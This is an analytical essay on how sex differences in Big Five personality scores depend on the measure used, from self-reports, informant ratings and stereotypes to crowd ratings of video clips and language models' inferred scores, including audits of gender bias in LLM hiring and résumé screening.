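Mohamed and Schuller regard questionnaires as less open to bias than crowd workers' ratings, because people answer for themselves. But people may apply their beliefs about women and men in general to themselves. Weisberg and colleagues warn that their results may show how men and women "perceive and report on themselves", which may not match how they behave or how others see them.

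### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Most people respond to the questionnaire item "is compassionate, has a soft heart" by consulting a general idea of what they are like rather than counting their compassionate acts. That idea may include beliefs about what women or men are supposed to be like. A woman who thinks of women as caring may agree more strongly than her behaviour warrants, and a man who thinks worrying is unmanly may play down his own worries. These errors make the sex difference in self-reports larger than the difference in behaviour.

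The other error comes from comparison. To decide whether she "worries a lot", a woman needs some idea of how much other people worry. *How are personality judgments made?* argues that personality judgements are wholly relative. In its five experiments, people rated the same person differently depending on where the person's behaviour ranked in a comparison group and where it fell within the group's range. The article draws on range-frequency theory, which treats a judgement as a weighted average of the two:

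judgement = w × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + (1 − w) × (share of the group below x)

Suppose a man starts eight conversations with strangers in a month. The men he knows start between zero and ten, and he ranks above 80% of them. The women he knows start between zero and sixteen, and he ranks above half of them. If his position in the range and his rank are weighted equally, he scores 0.80 when he compares himself with the men and 0.50 with the women.

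If everyone compares themselves only with their own sex, their answers will show no sex difference, however large the real one is. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this argument in *Men and Women Are Really Different*. He calculates that if half of the respondents compare themselves with people in general and half with their own sex, the true gap is twice the measured one. If only a tenth compare themselves with people in general, the true gap is ten times the measured one. He concludes that women and men differ more than questionnaires suggest.

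That conclusion only follows if the first error is small. Let k be the share of respondents who compare themselves with their own sex, and n the amount that gender norms add to the gap. Then

measured gap = (1 − k) × true gap + n

A measured neuroticism gap of 0.40 is consistent with a true gap of 0.80 (if k is 0.5 and n is zero) or of 0.20 (if k is zero and n is 0.20). If k is 0.5 and n is 0.20, the errors cancel and the true gap is also 0.40. A larger sample doesn't help to tell these cases apart, because it only makes the estimate of the measured gap more precise.

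Caplan wrote that he knew of no psychologist who had checked for the comparison effect, and a reader pointed him to an experiment. In *At the interface of social cognition and psychometrics*, Lukaszewski, Roney and colleagues (2013) varied the sex of the people with whom participants compared themselves, and the sex differences in their answers changed. According to the reader, the differences became much larger when the instructions specified humans in general. To estimate k, we also need to know whom people compare themselves with when the instructions don't specify a group. If their ordinary answers resemble those they give when told to compare themselves with their own sex, k is large.

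The same effect could distort comparisons between populations. In Weisberg's sample, Asian participants rated themselves as less agreeable than White participants. The researchers suggest that the Asian participants may have judged themselves against a culture where consideration for others is the norm. The effect might also contribute to the smaller sex differences in less equal countries. If women and men there lead more separate lives, they may compare themselves more with their own sex, which would raise k and shrink the measured gap.

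### Asking about the present moment

If broad questions invite people to describe their self-image, narrower questions should reduce its influence on their answers. In experience sampling, participants report how they are feeling or behaving at that moment, several times a day or week. Psychologists call these reports states, and averaging a person's states gives an alternative to the usual trait score.

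*Gender Differences in Personality Traits and Average Personality States* (2025) compared questionnaire answers with averages of people's reports about how they were at the moment, in German-speaking samples of 324 older and 1,685 younger adults. On the questionnaire, women and men differed in emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism), agreeableness and conscientiousness. In the averaged reports, these differences were smaller and not statistically significant. The paper presents this as support for the theory that people rely on stereotypes and identity more when answering general questions about themselves than when reporting on the moment.

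A non-significant result is more informative when the sample is larger. If the sexes are equally represented, the standard error of d is about 2/√N, which is 0.11 for the older adults and 0.05 for the younger ones. Among the older adults, a measured gap of 0.20 would not have reached significance. Among the younger adults, who form the larger sample, the measured gap must have been below about 0.10. That is hard to reconcile with a true gap of 0.40 in the averaged states, so the result for the younger adults is evidence that the two methods produce different gaps.

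Random noise in the momentary reports probably can't explain that. If lasting differences between people make up 30% of the variance in single reports, and each person gives 13 reports, each person's average has a reliability of about 0.85. Noise would then shrink a gap of 0.40 only to 0.37.

A more serious problem is that average states may differ from traits. Neuroticism is partly a readiness to react badly to threats, and most moments contain no threat. If women were 0.5 points more anxious than men in stressful moments but equally anxious otherwise, and a tenth of moments were stressful, their average anxiety would differ by only 0.05 points. A questionnaire with an item such as "handles stress well" could show a much larger gap, and both results would be correct. *Personality states* (2025), a review of the field, reports that average states and traits partly agree but differ significantly.

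Some questions about people's current behaviour also make little sense when they are asked. Someone alone at a desk can't easily report how considerate they are being. *What Happens When You Add a ‘Not Relevant’ Response Option* tested this with 248 people, offering a "not relevant" answer in half of the design. Participants used the option often, depending on the situation and especially on whether it was social. The option also affected the average scores. If people without that option choose a neutral answer, those answers dilute any difference that exists when the question does apply.

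Momentary reports are also self-reports, so gender norms can affect them too. A woman who thinks of herself as anxious may apply that idea to how she feels this afternoon, and a man may judge his present mood by what is usual for men. The study makes it more likely that gender norms contribute to questionnaire gaps, but we can't treat the difference between the questionnaire and momentary gaps as a measure of bias.

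### Whether the questions work the same way for women and men

Psychologists have a formal test for some of these problems. They model the answer to each item as

answer = b + a × trait + error

Here a is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and b is how readily people agree with the item at a given trait level. Measurement invariance means a and b are the same in every group. Metric invariance requires only a to be the same, and it lets researchers compare how people rank within each group. Scalar invariance also requires b to be the same, and researchers usually want it before they compare averages.

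Suppose women and men are equally agreeable, but men rate themselves 0.3 points lower on "has a soft heart" because the phrase sounds unmanly to them. On a twelve-item scale, this lowers men's average by 0.025 points, which hardly matters. If four of the twelve items have the same problem, men's average falls by 0.10 points, or 0.14 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.70. The test can detect this because women and men differ more on those four items than their answers to the other eight would predict.

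But if men rate themselves 0.3 points too low on all twelve items, no item stands out, so the model attributes the whole difference to the trait. The scale passes the test even though it exaggerates the gap by 0.43 standard deviations. The test can also miss own-sex comparison if it affects every item about equally. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to distrust a gap, but a scale can pass and still have either of the errors that matter most here.

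Correcting for random error does not remove an error that all of a person's answers share. The large latent differences that Del Giudice's team estimated from the 16PF therefore still depend on women's and men's answers being comparable.

### What acquaintances see

Researchers can also check self-reports by asking people who know the person. For *Universal features of personality traits from the observer's perspective* (2005), Robert McCrae and colleagues had college students in 50 cultures choose a man or woman they knew well and describe that person on a Big Five questionnaire. The sex differences in these 11,985 descriptions resembled those in self-reports and were again largest in Western cultures.

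*Gender Stereotypes of Personality* (Löckenhoff, Chan and colleagues, 2014) combined these ratings with similar ones of adolescents and compared them with self-reports from 22,642 people in 26 countries. The neuroticism gap was 0.48 in self-reports and 0.43 in acquaintances' ratings. The agreeableness gap was smaller in acquaintances' ratings (0.25, against 0.45 in self-reports), while the conscientiousness gap was larger (0.27, against 0.11). Gaps in some of the facets explain these differences. The table gives them in standard deviations, and a positive number means that women scored higher. The last column shows how students in 26 countries described typical women and men.

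| Facet | Self-reports | Acquaintances' ratings | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Angry hostility | 0.15 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Straightforwardness | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Assertiveness | −0.19 | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| Competence | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Interest in ideas | −0.22 | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Order | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

The sex difference in anxiety is the same whether people rate themselves or others rate them. This is evidence against the view that the difference exists only in how women and men see themselves. It isn't decisive, because friends learn about someone's anxiety partly from what she tells them, and they may share her beliefs about women.

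Men rated their own competence higher than women rated theirs, but acquaintances saw no difference. Weisberg and colleagues mention a similar pattern in self-estimates of intelligence, which psychologists have called male hubris and female humility. Much of the agreeableness gap also seems to depend on who is judging. Women described themselves as considerably more straightforward than men did, but acquaintances noticed only a small difference. Women may overrate their own straightforwardness, men may admit more readily to manipulating others, or acquaintances may not notice manipulation because people try to hide it.

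The self-reports and acquaintances' ratings describe different people, and only the acquaintances' ratings include adolescents, so a discrepancy of 0.10 on one facet may mean nothing. The similarity across all 30 facets is harder to dismiss, since the sex differences in self-reports and in acquaintances' ratings correlated at 0.78.

In *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, Kim and colleagues pooled 152 samples with 33,033 participants to see whether people rate themselves more favourably than others rate them. The averages of self-reports and informant reports differed by only 0.038 standard deviations. A moderate difference appeared only when the other raters were strangers, who seemed to judge people more harshly.

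This counts against a general tendency to self-flattery, but it doesn't settle anything about sex differences. If women rated themselves 0.10 too high on agreeableness and men rated themselves 0.10 too low, the errors would cancel in the overall average but add 0.20 to the gap between women and men. To check this, researchers need to compare self-ratings with informant ratings separately for each sex.

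In *Do self-reports and informant-ratings measure the same personality constructs?*, Mõttus and colleagues applied the tests of invariance to self-reports and informant reports instead of to women and men. Four of the five traits and 26 of the 30 facets had metric invariance, so both sources can be used to rank people. But 28 of the 35 scales failed the test for scalar invariance, so an average of 3.5 from people rating themselves may indicate a different level of the trait than an average of 3.5 from their friends.

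That failure distorts comparisons of overall averages more than comparisons of sex differences. If friends rate everyone 0.2 points higher than people rate themselves, the 0.2 cancels out when we subtract men's average from women's. It would distort the sex difference only if friends raised their ratings of one sex more than the other.

### Whether the ratings repeat stereotypes

Friends and self-raters could still agree because they have absorbed the same stereotypes. Testing this requires knowing what the stereotypes are. Löckenhoff and colleagues asked 3,323 people in 26 countries, most of them students in their early twenties, to describe the typical adolescent, adult and old person in their country. Participants in Switzerland, for example, completed the sentence "In Switzerland, adolescent boys are likely to be..." by choosing a point between "anxious, nervous, worrying" and "at ease,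 calm, relaxed". Each participant described only males or only females, so nobody had to compare the sexes directly.

The stereotypes were fairly accurate compared with the other ratings. The average sex difference across the facets, ignoring direction, was 0.17 in the stereotypes, 0.20 in self-reports and 0.17 in acquaintances' ratings. So the students did not exaggerate the differences overall, although they overstated the one in tidiness and understated the one in anxiety.

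Stereotypes may match personality ratings because people notice real differences, or because the stereotypes shape how people describe themselves and their friends. The stereotypes correlated at 0.47 with self-reports, and self-reports that mainly repeated stereotypes should match them more closely than this. The correlation with acquaintances' ratings was higher, at 0.67, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. On some facets, self-reports contradict the stereotypes. Women reported slightly more anger than men, and men reported more interest in ideas, the opposite of what the students expected.

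If we use the three correlations to hold the sex differences in acquaintances' ratings constant, stereotypes have almost no relationship with self-reports (a partial correlation of about −0.11). If we hold self-reports constant instead, stereotypes still correlate with acquaintances' ratings at about 0.55. These figures are rough because they are based on only 30 facets. They suggest that stereotypes affect how people describe their friends more than how they describe themselves. They could also mean that stereotypes come from watching other people, and so resemble what acquaintances can observe.

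Order illustrates how hard it is to choose between self-reports and other people's judgements. The gap between women and men is 0.08 in self-reports, 0.27 in acquaintances' ratings and 0.41 in stereotypes. Acquaintances may be crediting women with tidiness they don't have. Or women may be comparing their own tidiness with that of other women, which would hide a real difference.

Löckenhoff and colleagues think that stereotypes may depend more on perceptions of actual sex differences than on cultural roles. They found no statistically significant relationship between the size of a country's stereotypes and its gender equality, development or values. This supports their view only weakly because they had data from at most 26 countries. Students' beliefs about the typical woman may also differ from women's beliefs about how they ought to be, and the latter are what would distort self-reports.

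### Which judge to trust for which trait

The psychologist Simine Vazire's self–other knowledge asymmetry model, published in 2010, suggests that the better source depends on the trait. People should be better judges of their own hard-to-observe traits, such as anxiety, because they have access to thoughts and feelings that others have to guess. But when a trait is highly desirable or undesirable, people's wish to think well of themselves biases their self-reports, so others should judge it better. Extraversion is easy to see and less tied to moral judgement, so most judges should rate it reasonably well.

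By this account, self-reports deserve more weight on neuroticism, where the gap is 0.48. On agreeableness, the acquaintances' figure of 0.25 may be more accurate than the self-reported 0.45, because few people like to think of themselves as disagreeable. However, the model concerns how well each judge distinguishes one person from another, and a judge who does this very well could still add the same amount to every woman's score.

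Self-reports and informants' reports can be compared by how well they predict outcomes outside the questionnaire. *The Role of Personality in the Mental and Physical Health* made this comparison in 283 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attack, each paired with an informant. Over three years, only the responders' own reports were uniquely related to stressful events and everyday functioning. Both sources made unique contributions to predicting mental disorder diagnoses and treatment costs. For daily activity and body mass index, the informants' reports accounted for everything the self-reports predicted, and predicted more besides.

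The last result is the most informative because the researchers class those two outcomes as objective. When a questionnaire predicts another self-reported outcome, the two may agree only because the same person answered both. But the study covers health in one unusual group of people and doesn't report whether either source was fairer to women or to men. Testing for this would require comparing the average outcomes of women and men with the same score. If women with a given agreeableness score behaved less agreeably than men with that score, self-reports would be overstating the sex difference, provided the outcome measure wasn't itself biased by sex.

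### The reversed pattern in video clips

Crowd workers who rated the clips in First Impressions perceived a different pattern of sex differences. Escalante and colleagues report the correlation between each label and being female, which converts to a standardized gap. The dataset recorded the opposite of neuroticism, so the table reverses the sign for that trait. The other three columns come from Löckenhoff and colleagues.

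| Trait | Self-reports | Acquaintances' ratings | Stereotypes | Strangers' ratings of clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Extraversion | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Openness | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

The two traits with the largest sex differences in self-reports have the smallest in clip ratings, where the differences run slightly the other way. Extraversion and openness have smaller differences in self-reports and larger ones in clip ratings. Across the five traits, the two sets of differences correlate at −0.85. Five traits are too few for a formal conclusion, but the traits' order in clip ratings is almost the reverse of their order in self-reports.

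Part of this is easy to explain, because strangers can only respond to what they can see. If raters treat women and men alike and sex affects their ratings only through the trait, then

gap in ratings = gap in trait × correlation between ratings and trait

For the video interviews in *AVI-Personality*, that correlation was 0.25 for agreeableness and 0.42 for extraversion. Given the self-reported gaps above, we would expect gaps of about 0.11 in strangers' ratings of agreeableness and 0.08 in their ratings of extraversion. The actual agreeableness gap of −0.05 is a little lower than predicted, but strangers probably learn less from a 15-second clip than from an interview. The same goes for neuroticism, which is even harder to see. Only the extraversion gap, which is about five times the predicted size, needs an explanation.

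The word "friendly" in the workers' question explains some of the difference. In Löckenhoff's figures, the sex gap in warmth, a facet of extraversion, is 0.27 in self-reports and 0.18 in acquaintances' ratings. But if strangers judge warmth about as well as they judge extraversion, the gap in their ratings should be 0.11 at most.

Measured stereotypes about women and men don't match the workers' ratings, though a worker with only a few seconds to judge might rely on such beliefs. Students thought of typical women as more agreeable than men by 0.40 and more extraverted by only 0.06. Workers who relied on these stereotypes would have produced a large gap in agreeableness and almost none in extraversion.

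Stereotypes vary by country. On a similar measure, American students saw women as more agreeable by 0.64, while a sample of only 49 Indian students saw men as more agreeable by 0.24. Amazon Mechanical Turk has many workers in both countries, so opposing stereotypes could in principle have cancelled each other out. That might explain the missing agreeableness gap, but not the large extraversion gap.

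An experiment on voices gives the stereotype explanation better support. Dennhag, Steinvall and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring gender stereotypes about interpersonal behavior and personality factors*, recorded two actors playing students working on a joint thesis. They altered the pitch to make two versions, one in which the main speaker sounded like a woman and her partner like a man, and one with the sexes reversed. The words, pauses and intonation stayed the same. Half of a class of 101 Swedish psychology students heard one version and half heard the other. Both groups rated the main speaker on ten Big Five items.

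| Trait | Approximate advantage of the female-sounding version (d) |
|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.81 |
| Agreeableness | 0.55 |
| Extraversion | 0.46 |
| Openness | 0.46 |
| Emotional stability | Not significant |

The effects on extraversion and openness are close to the gaps in First Impressions, and in the experiment they can't come from the speaker's personality. Stereotypes about typical women and reactions to a particular female voice may be different things. However, the experiment reproduces only half of the pattern, because it also produced large effects on agreeableness and conscientiousness that First Impressions lacks.

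Its estimates are also imprecise. With about 50 listeners per version, the true effect on extraversion could be anywhere from under 0.1 to nearly 0.9. The listeners also heard only one main speaker, who was slightly dominant and demanding in the script. The partner's voice changed as well, so one group heard a man being demanding towards a woman and the other heard the reverse. Some of the difference in agreeableness may be a reaction to that pairing, which is absent when a YouTuber talks alone to a camera.

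**Appearance.** Facial expression fits the pattern better than attractiveness does. According to research summarised in *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis*, expression is the main reason impressions of the same person vary between images. If the women in the clips smiled more, workers might have found them friendlier without finding them kinder or more honest. The preference for attractive faces that Jacques Junior and colleagues found might also favour women, but it should raise their agreeableness scores as well.

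YouTubers are not a random sample of women and men, and this selection could produce the whole gap in strangers' ratings of extraversion. Suppose the sexes are equally extraverted, but only the most extraverted 20% of women and 30% of men post videos of themselves. The women who post would then be more extraverted than the men who post, by about 0.49 standard deviations of the posters' scores. Strangers would see only part of that difference, so the selection would have to be stronger than this to produce a gap of 0.43 in their ratings. Women appear in 54% of the training clips, so there is no sign that fewer women than men post videos, but the dataset's makers chose which videos to include.

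**Behaviour on camera.** Women may also act more outgoing than men when they film themselves, even if they don't at other times. The labels do depend on the moment. Escalante and colleagues found that extraversion scores for clips cut from the same video typically varied by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly half of the spread across all clips, though some of that variation is noise in the workers' choices. If women were livelier on camera, the workers described the clips correctly, and the labels would be wrong only as a measure of what the speakers are like elsewhere.

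The rating task may also have played a part. Someone who rates one man on a scale can call him friendly compared with other men, which hides a difference between the sexes. A worker who must choose between a man and a woman can't do this as easily. Pairwise choices may therefore reveal differences that scale ratings understate, though this should have widened the agreeableness gap too.

Other studies in which people rated strangers don't show the same reversal. Löckenhoff and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which participants rated unknown women higher than unknown men on agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, but not on extraversion. In Booth's mock interviews, raters' extraversion scores for women and men differed by only 0.09. Those students had not chosen to post videos of themselves, they all faced the same task, and the raters had training. Any of these differences could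 explain the smaller gap, but together they suggest that the 0.43 difference has more to do with YouTube clips and how workers compared them than with women and men in general.

Researchers could measure how much of the gap is label bias by repeating Dennhag's experiment on the clips. They would alter the speaker's apparent sex in a sample of First Impressions videos, leave the words and movements unchanged, and have new workers judge each altered clip against the same clips as the original. If clips won more often when the speaker appeared to be a woman, the difference would measure how much workers add for sex alone. With no difference, the gap would have to come from what the speakers said and did.

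## What trained models do with sex differences

A model trained on First Impressions learns the crowd workers' pattern, so it tends to score women higher on extraversion and openness but not on agreeableness. A large language model can score personality without training on such ratings, in which case any sex difference in its scores must come from its general training, the prompt or what the person wrote. For either kind of model, we can check whether the sex difference in its scores matches, exaggerates or reverses the one in self-reports.

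### Rating a candidate from sex alone

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, told six language models to act as a hiring manager who had just hired "Candidate A" and to rate the candidate on the 100 items of the HEXACO questionnaire. The prompt gave no information about the candidate except their sex. Each model did this 400 times per sex in each of four languages. The researchers also varied which number meant "strongly agree" between runs, so that a tendency to answer "5" couldn't affect the results.

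They compared these ratings with published self-reports from 48 countries. The table gives the standardized gap (d) in emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. A positive number means higher scores for women. The first row shows self-reports from the United States, Korea, Japan and Hong Kong.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
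| Self-reports | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

In languages other than English, the three American models always showed a larger sex gap than local people's self-reports did. The three models made for East Asian users mostly showed a much smaller one. Choi and colleagues emphasise that Claude's gap in Korean was five times the gap in Koreans' self-reports.

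That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because d is calculated differently in each case. In a survey, the gap between women and men is divided by how much people differ from one another. In this experiment, every run described the same anonymous candidate, so the gap is divided by how much one model's answers vary between runs. If women average 0.30 points higher than men and people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.60, d is 0.50. A model that reproduced the 0.30-point gap exactly, but whose answers had a standard deviation of only 0.15 between runs, would have a d of 2.0. Choi and colleagues discuss a related problem with Gemini, whose answers cover a narrow part of the scale, and say that other effect-size formulas give a similar overall pattern. A gap in scale points would be easier to compare with self-reports.

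This problem affects the facet results less, since the denominator can't change the direction of a gap. Syn-Pro's overall gap in Japanese, 0.54, is close to the Japanese self-reported gap of 0.47, so an auditor who checked only the broad trait would have called the model accurate. But its gap in sentimentality was larger than in self-reports (0.63 against 0.39), and its gap in anxiety was slightly reversed (−0.04 against 0.14).

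Whether a gap is an error here also depends on the standard. By Kelley's formula, a model that knows only someone's sex should predict the average for that sex, so its gap in points should equal the real gap. If models should ignore sex, there should be no gap. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) changes the sex of people in image captions and uses equal outputs as its standard, partly because there is no objective record of how often women and men feel each emotion. Researchers at least have self-reports of personality.

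Employers usually know more about a candidate than their sex, so sex should matter less. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) had people and 14 language models rate how likeable employees seemed as colleagues, based on full profiles, then swapped the gendered names and pronouns. The swap hardly changed the human ratings, and the models' average ratings of the profiles correlated with the human ratings at 0.98 in both versions. The study did not measure Big Five traits.

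### Answering in someone else's place

Researchers also ask language models to fill in questionnaires as if they were a certain kind of person. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) did this for eight roles, including "female", with questionnaires about personal values. Taking on a role shifted the models' answers 3 to 3.5 times as much as the real groups differ. The shifts were often in the right direction, especially for young people, where the pattern across the values had a similarity of 0.95 to the real one (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation). For women, the similarity on the longer questionnaire was only 0.06, so the shifts had almost no relation to how real women's answers differ.

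In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three open models Facebook users' posts and had them complete the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 as each user. Their answers were not consistently closer to the user's own with the posts than without them. For users with very high or very low scores, the models' answers often stayed near the middle of the scale. When given a stated trait profile instead, GPT-4 produced fairly consistent answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism, so the questionnaire itself was not the obstacle, at least for GPT-4.

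Di Cursi's team looked at accuracy rather than sex differences, but their result matters here because a small gap between predictions for women and men can come from weak predictions. For example, a model that gives everyone a 3 shows no gap, but its scores contain no information about anyone's personality. Weak predictions are common in this field. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) found that most methods agreed only to a limited extent with validated trait scores.

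### Inferring traits from Facebook posts

The most useful comparison of inferred and self-reported gaps comes from an older study, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023). It used data from 1,000 adult Facebook users, 63% of them women, who had completed a 100-item Big Five questionnaire. Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each user's latest 200 status updates in batches of 20, asked for ratings from 1 to 5 and averaged the results. The prompt did not include anyone's sex. The inferred scores correlated with self-reports at 0.27 on average for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4.

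The gaps below come from converting the paper's t-statistics to d. With this sample, "not significant" means a gap smaller than about 0.13.

| Trait | Self-reports | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Not significant | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness | Not significant | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Extraversion | Not significant | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Agreeableness | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Neuroticism | 0.43 | Not significant | Not significant |

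Both models exaggerated the agreeableness gap about sixfold and produced gaps in three traits where self-reports showed none. They also missed the neuroticism gap, the largest in the self-reports.

The missing neuroticism gap is the least surprising result. Under the formula applied earlier to strangers' ratings, a model as accurate as GPT-4 that responded only to the trait would show a neuroticism gap of 0.43 × 0.29, or about 0.12. This study would probably have missed a gap that small. The same calculation gives only 0.05 for agreeableness. GPT-4 also does not behave like a calibrated model that uses sex to make up for weak evidence. At this accuracy, such a model would show gaps of about 0.5 in agreeableness and about 2.1 in neuroticism.

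Women may write more affectionately on Facebook than equally agreeable men do, and GPT-4 may score this style as agreeableness. Alternatively, it may infer that the writer is a woman and rate her more favourably for that reason. Dennhag's voice experiment produced a similar pattern with identical words, so the pattern can arise without any difference in style, but both explanations remain possible for the Facebook posts.

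### Why the models seemed less accurate for men

A gap between women's and men's inferred scores may reflect a real difference rather than an error, so Peters and Matz also examined residuals, the differences between each person's inferred and self-reported scores. Subtracting the self-reported scores removes any sex difference in them, leaving only the model's departure from the self-reports.

The researchers compared the size of the residuals, ignoring direction, and found larger ones for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism in both models. They concluded that the models were less accurate for men. But the size of a residual depends partly on whether a model scores everyone too high or too low, and both models generally underestimated agreeableness. Suppose a woman and a man both rate themselves 3.8, and the model gives her 3.4 and him 3.1. The error is 0.4 for her and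 0.7 for him. If the model had scored both people a point higher, the errors would be 0.6 for her and 0.3 for him, and it would seem less accurate for women.

This explains every significant difference they found. For instance, GPT-4 overestimated extraversion in general and rated women higher than men on it, and extraversion was the only trait on which its residuals were larger for women. Within each sex, the inferred scores correlated with self-reports about equally well, so the models distinguished among men about as well as among women. Signed residuals are better for checking bias, because the average for women minus the average for men equals the sex gap in the model's outputs minus the gap in self-reports, in scale points.

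Peters and Matz also standardised the inferred scores separately for women and men, which removes the output gap. The correlations with self-reports did not change significantly. For agreeableness, GPT-4's gap carries a little information, because women do report slightly more agreeableness, but it is so large that it also adds a lot of irrelevant variation. Removing the gap removes both, and by a rough calculation the correlation stays at about 0.32. Someone who wants demographic parity could have it here without ranking people any less accurately. For the same reason, a developer who checks only the correlation won't notice that the gap is six times too large.

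### Telling the model who wrote the text

In *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested how stating a writer's sex in the prompt affects ChatGPT's personality judgments. They gave it tweets by 294 people who had answered a ten-item Big Five questionnaire and asked it to class each person as high or low on every trait. They then repeated the request with a note that the person was a woman or a man. The table shows the share classed as high in openness.

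| Source | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 51.0% | 52.4% | −1.4 points |
| ChatGPT, sex not stated | 74.8% | 70.1% | 4.7 points |
| ChatGPT, sex stated | 82.3% | 68.0% | 14.3 points |

The tweets were the same both times, so the note alone probably widened the gap. The note also raised the share of women classed as high in agreeableness by 8.1 points. Average accuracy across the traits went from 55.5% to 55.2%, so including the writer's sex did not help. It could hardly have helped with openness, because the women and men in the sample reported almost the same levels.

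Ji and colleagues report that ChatGPT tends to rate women higher on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. They point out that this doesn't fit the self-report literature, where the consistent gaps are in agreeableness and neuroticism. The note changed the number of women classed as high in openness by only 11, assuming the sample had 147 women and 147 men. The percentages fit those numbers, although the paper's table lists 174 of each.

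### Associations between words

Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, tested seven masked language models, an older type that predicts missing words. Developers have used such models to infer traits from job applications and interviews. The researchers took sentences such as "my mother is cautious", hid the gendered word and recorded how probable the model found it. Some words are common whatever the trait, so they compared this with the probability when the trait word was hidden too:

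association = log(P(gendered word | trait word shown) / P(gendered word | trait word hidden))

RoBERTa-large linked words for agreeable people more strongly with women, which matches self-reports, but BERT-large linked them more strongly with men. Models trained on broadly similar text can evidently learn opposite associations. RoBERTa-large's biggest gap was in extraversion, where men's and women's self-reports differ little. BERT-large weakly linked emotional stability with men, which also matches self-reports. Two versions of a third model, ALBERT, showed no meaningful gap on any trait.

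The main test used only favourable trait words. When the researchers added their opposites to RoBERTa-large's test and scored them in reverse, the agreeableness gap fell from −0.70 to −0.01 (a negative number favours women). If the model had linked women with agreeableness itself, it should also have linked words for disagreeable people with men, and the gap would have remained. Sentence wording also affected the results. BERT-large showed clear gaps in plain sentences but almost none in sentences containing the word "personality". These tests can reveal an association worth investigating, but they measure differences between sentences, so we can't compare the size of these gaps with gaps between people.

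### How sex reaches a model that isn't told it

Deleting names and pronouns from a text doesn't remove everything that indicates the writer's sex. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, provides the best recent evidence. Researchers at Bocconi University had preregistered the study as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024). According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), they had six language models each write 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations, 35,280 in total, and randomly varied the applicant's gender in the prompts. After they removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender with 81% accuracy.

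The applicants in these résumés were invented, so the signal comes from the models that wrote them rather than from anyone's personality. A program that scored personality from such résumés could find a sex difference among the invented applicants. The signal is also stronger than real Big Five differences could produce. With the gaps that Rammstedt's team found, someone who knew a person's scores on all five traits could still guess their sex correctly only 63% of the time.

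A scoring model can still favor one sex when it has to infer sex from a résumé's wording. Suppose it rates women 0.40 points higher than men with the same record when sex is stated. When sex isn't stated, suppose it scores each résumé according to the sex it infers, and is right for 81% of women and 81% of men. Then 81% of women and 19% of men get the extra 0.40 points, so the average gap falls only to (0.81 − 0.19) × 0.40, or about 0.25 points.

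The Bocconi team also had language models screen the applications. Women's and men's scores were almost equal on average across all occupations, but applicants tended to score lower in occupations where most workers are of the other sex. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of experts' comments on the paper, reports a score difference of about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. It also reports that women were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening in occupations where they hold under a tenth of the jobs.

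Asking the models to be neutral made little difference, but asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. More detail about education and experience reduced some of the differences in the generated résumés. *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026) found a similar division by occupation, using over 14,000 synthetic Mexican CVs and changing only the applicant's apparent gender.

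Screening scores differ from trait scores, but a language model that rates "assertiveness" for an engineering job and a nursing job could score men higher for one job and women higher for the other. An audit that pooled the two jobs would miss these gaps.

### A test against self-reports and informants

Some developers already check the direction of a model's errors. *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal, 2020) describes models trained on 5,845 interview videos from 810 jobseekers to predict raters' scores for positive emotion, confidence and engagement. The average errors for women and men differed by 3% to 14% of a standard deviation of the predictions, and the difference was statistically significant only for confidence.

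The models therefore added little to any gap in the raters' scores, but a check against the raters can't reveal their own bias. Singhania and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing raters from several ethnic groups and by asking about visible behaviour. Observers are arguably the right people to judge whether someone projects confidence, but not whether that person worries a lot.

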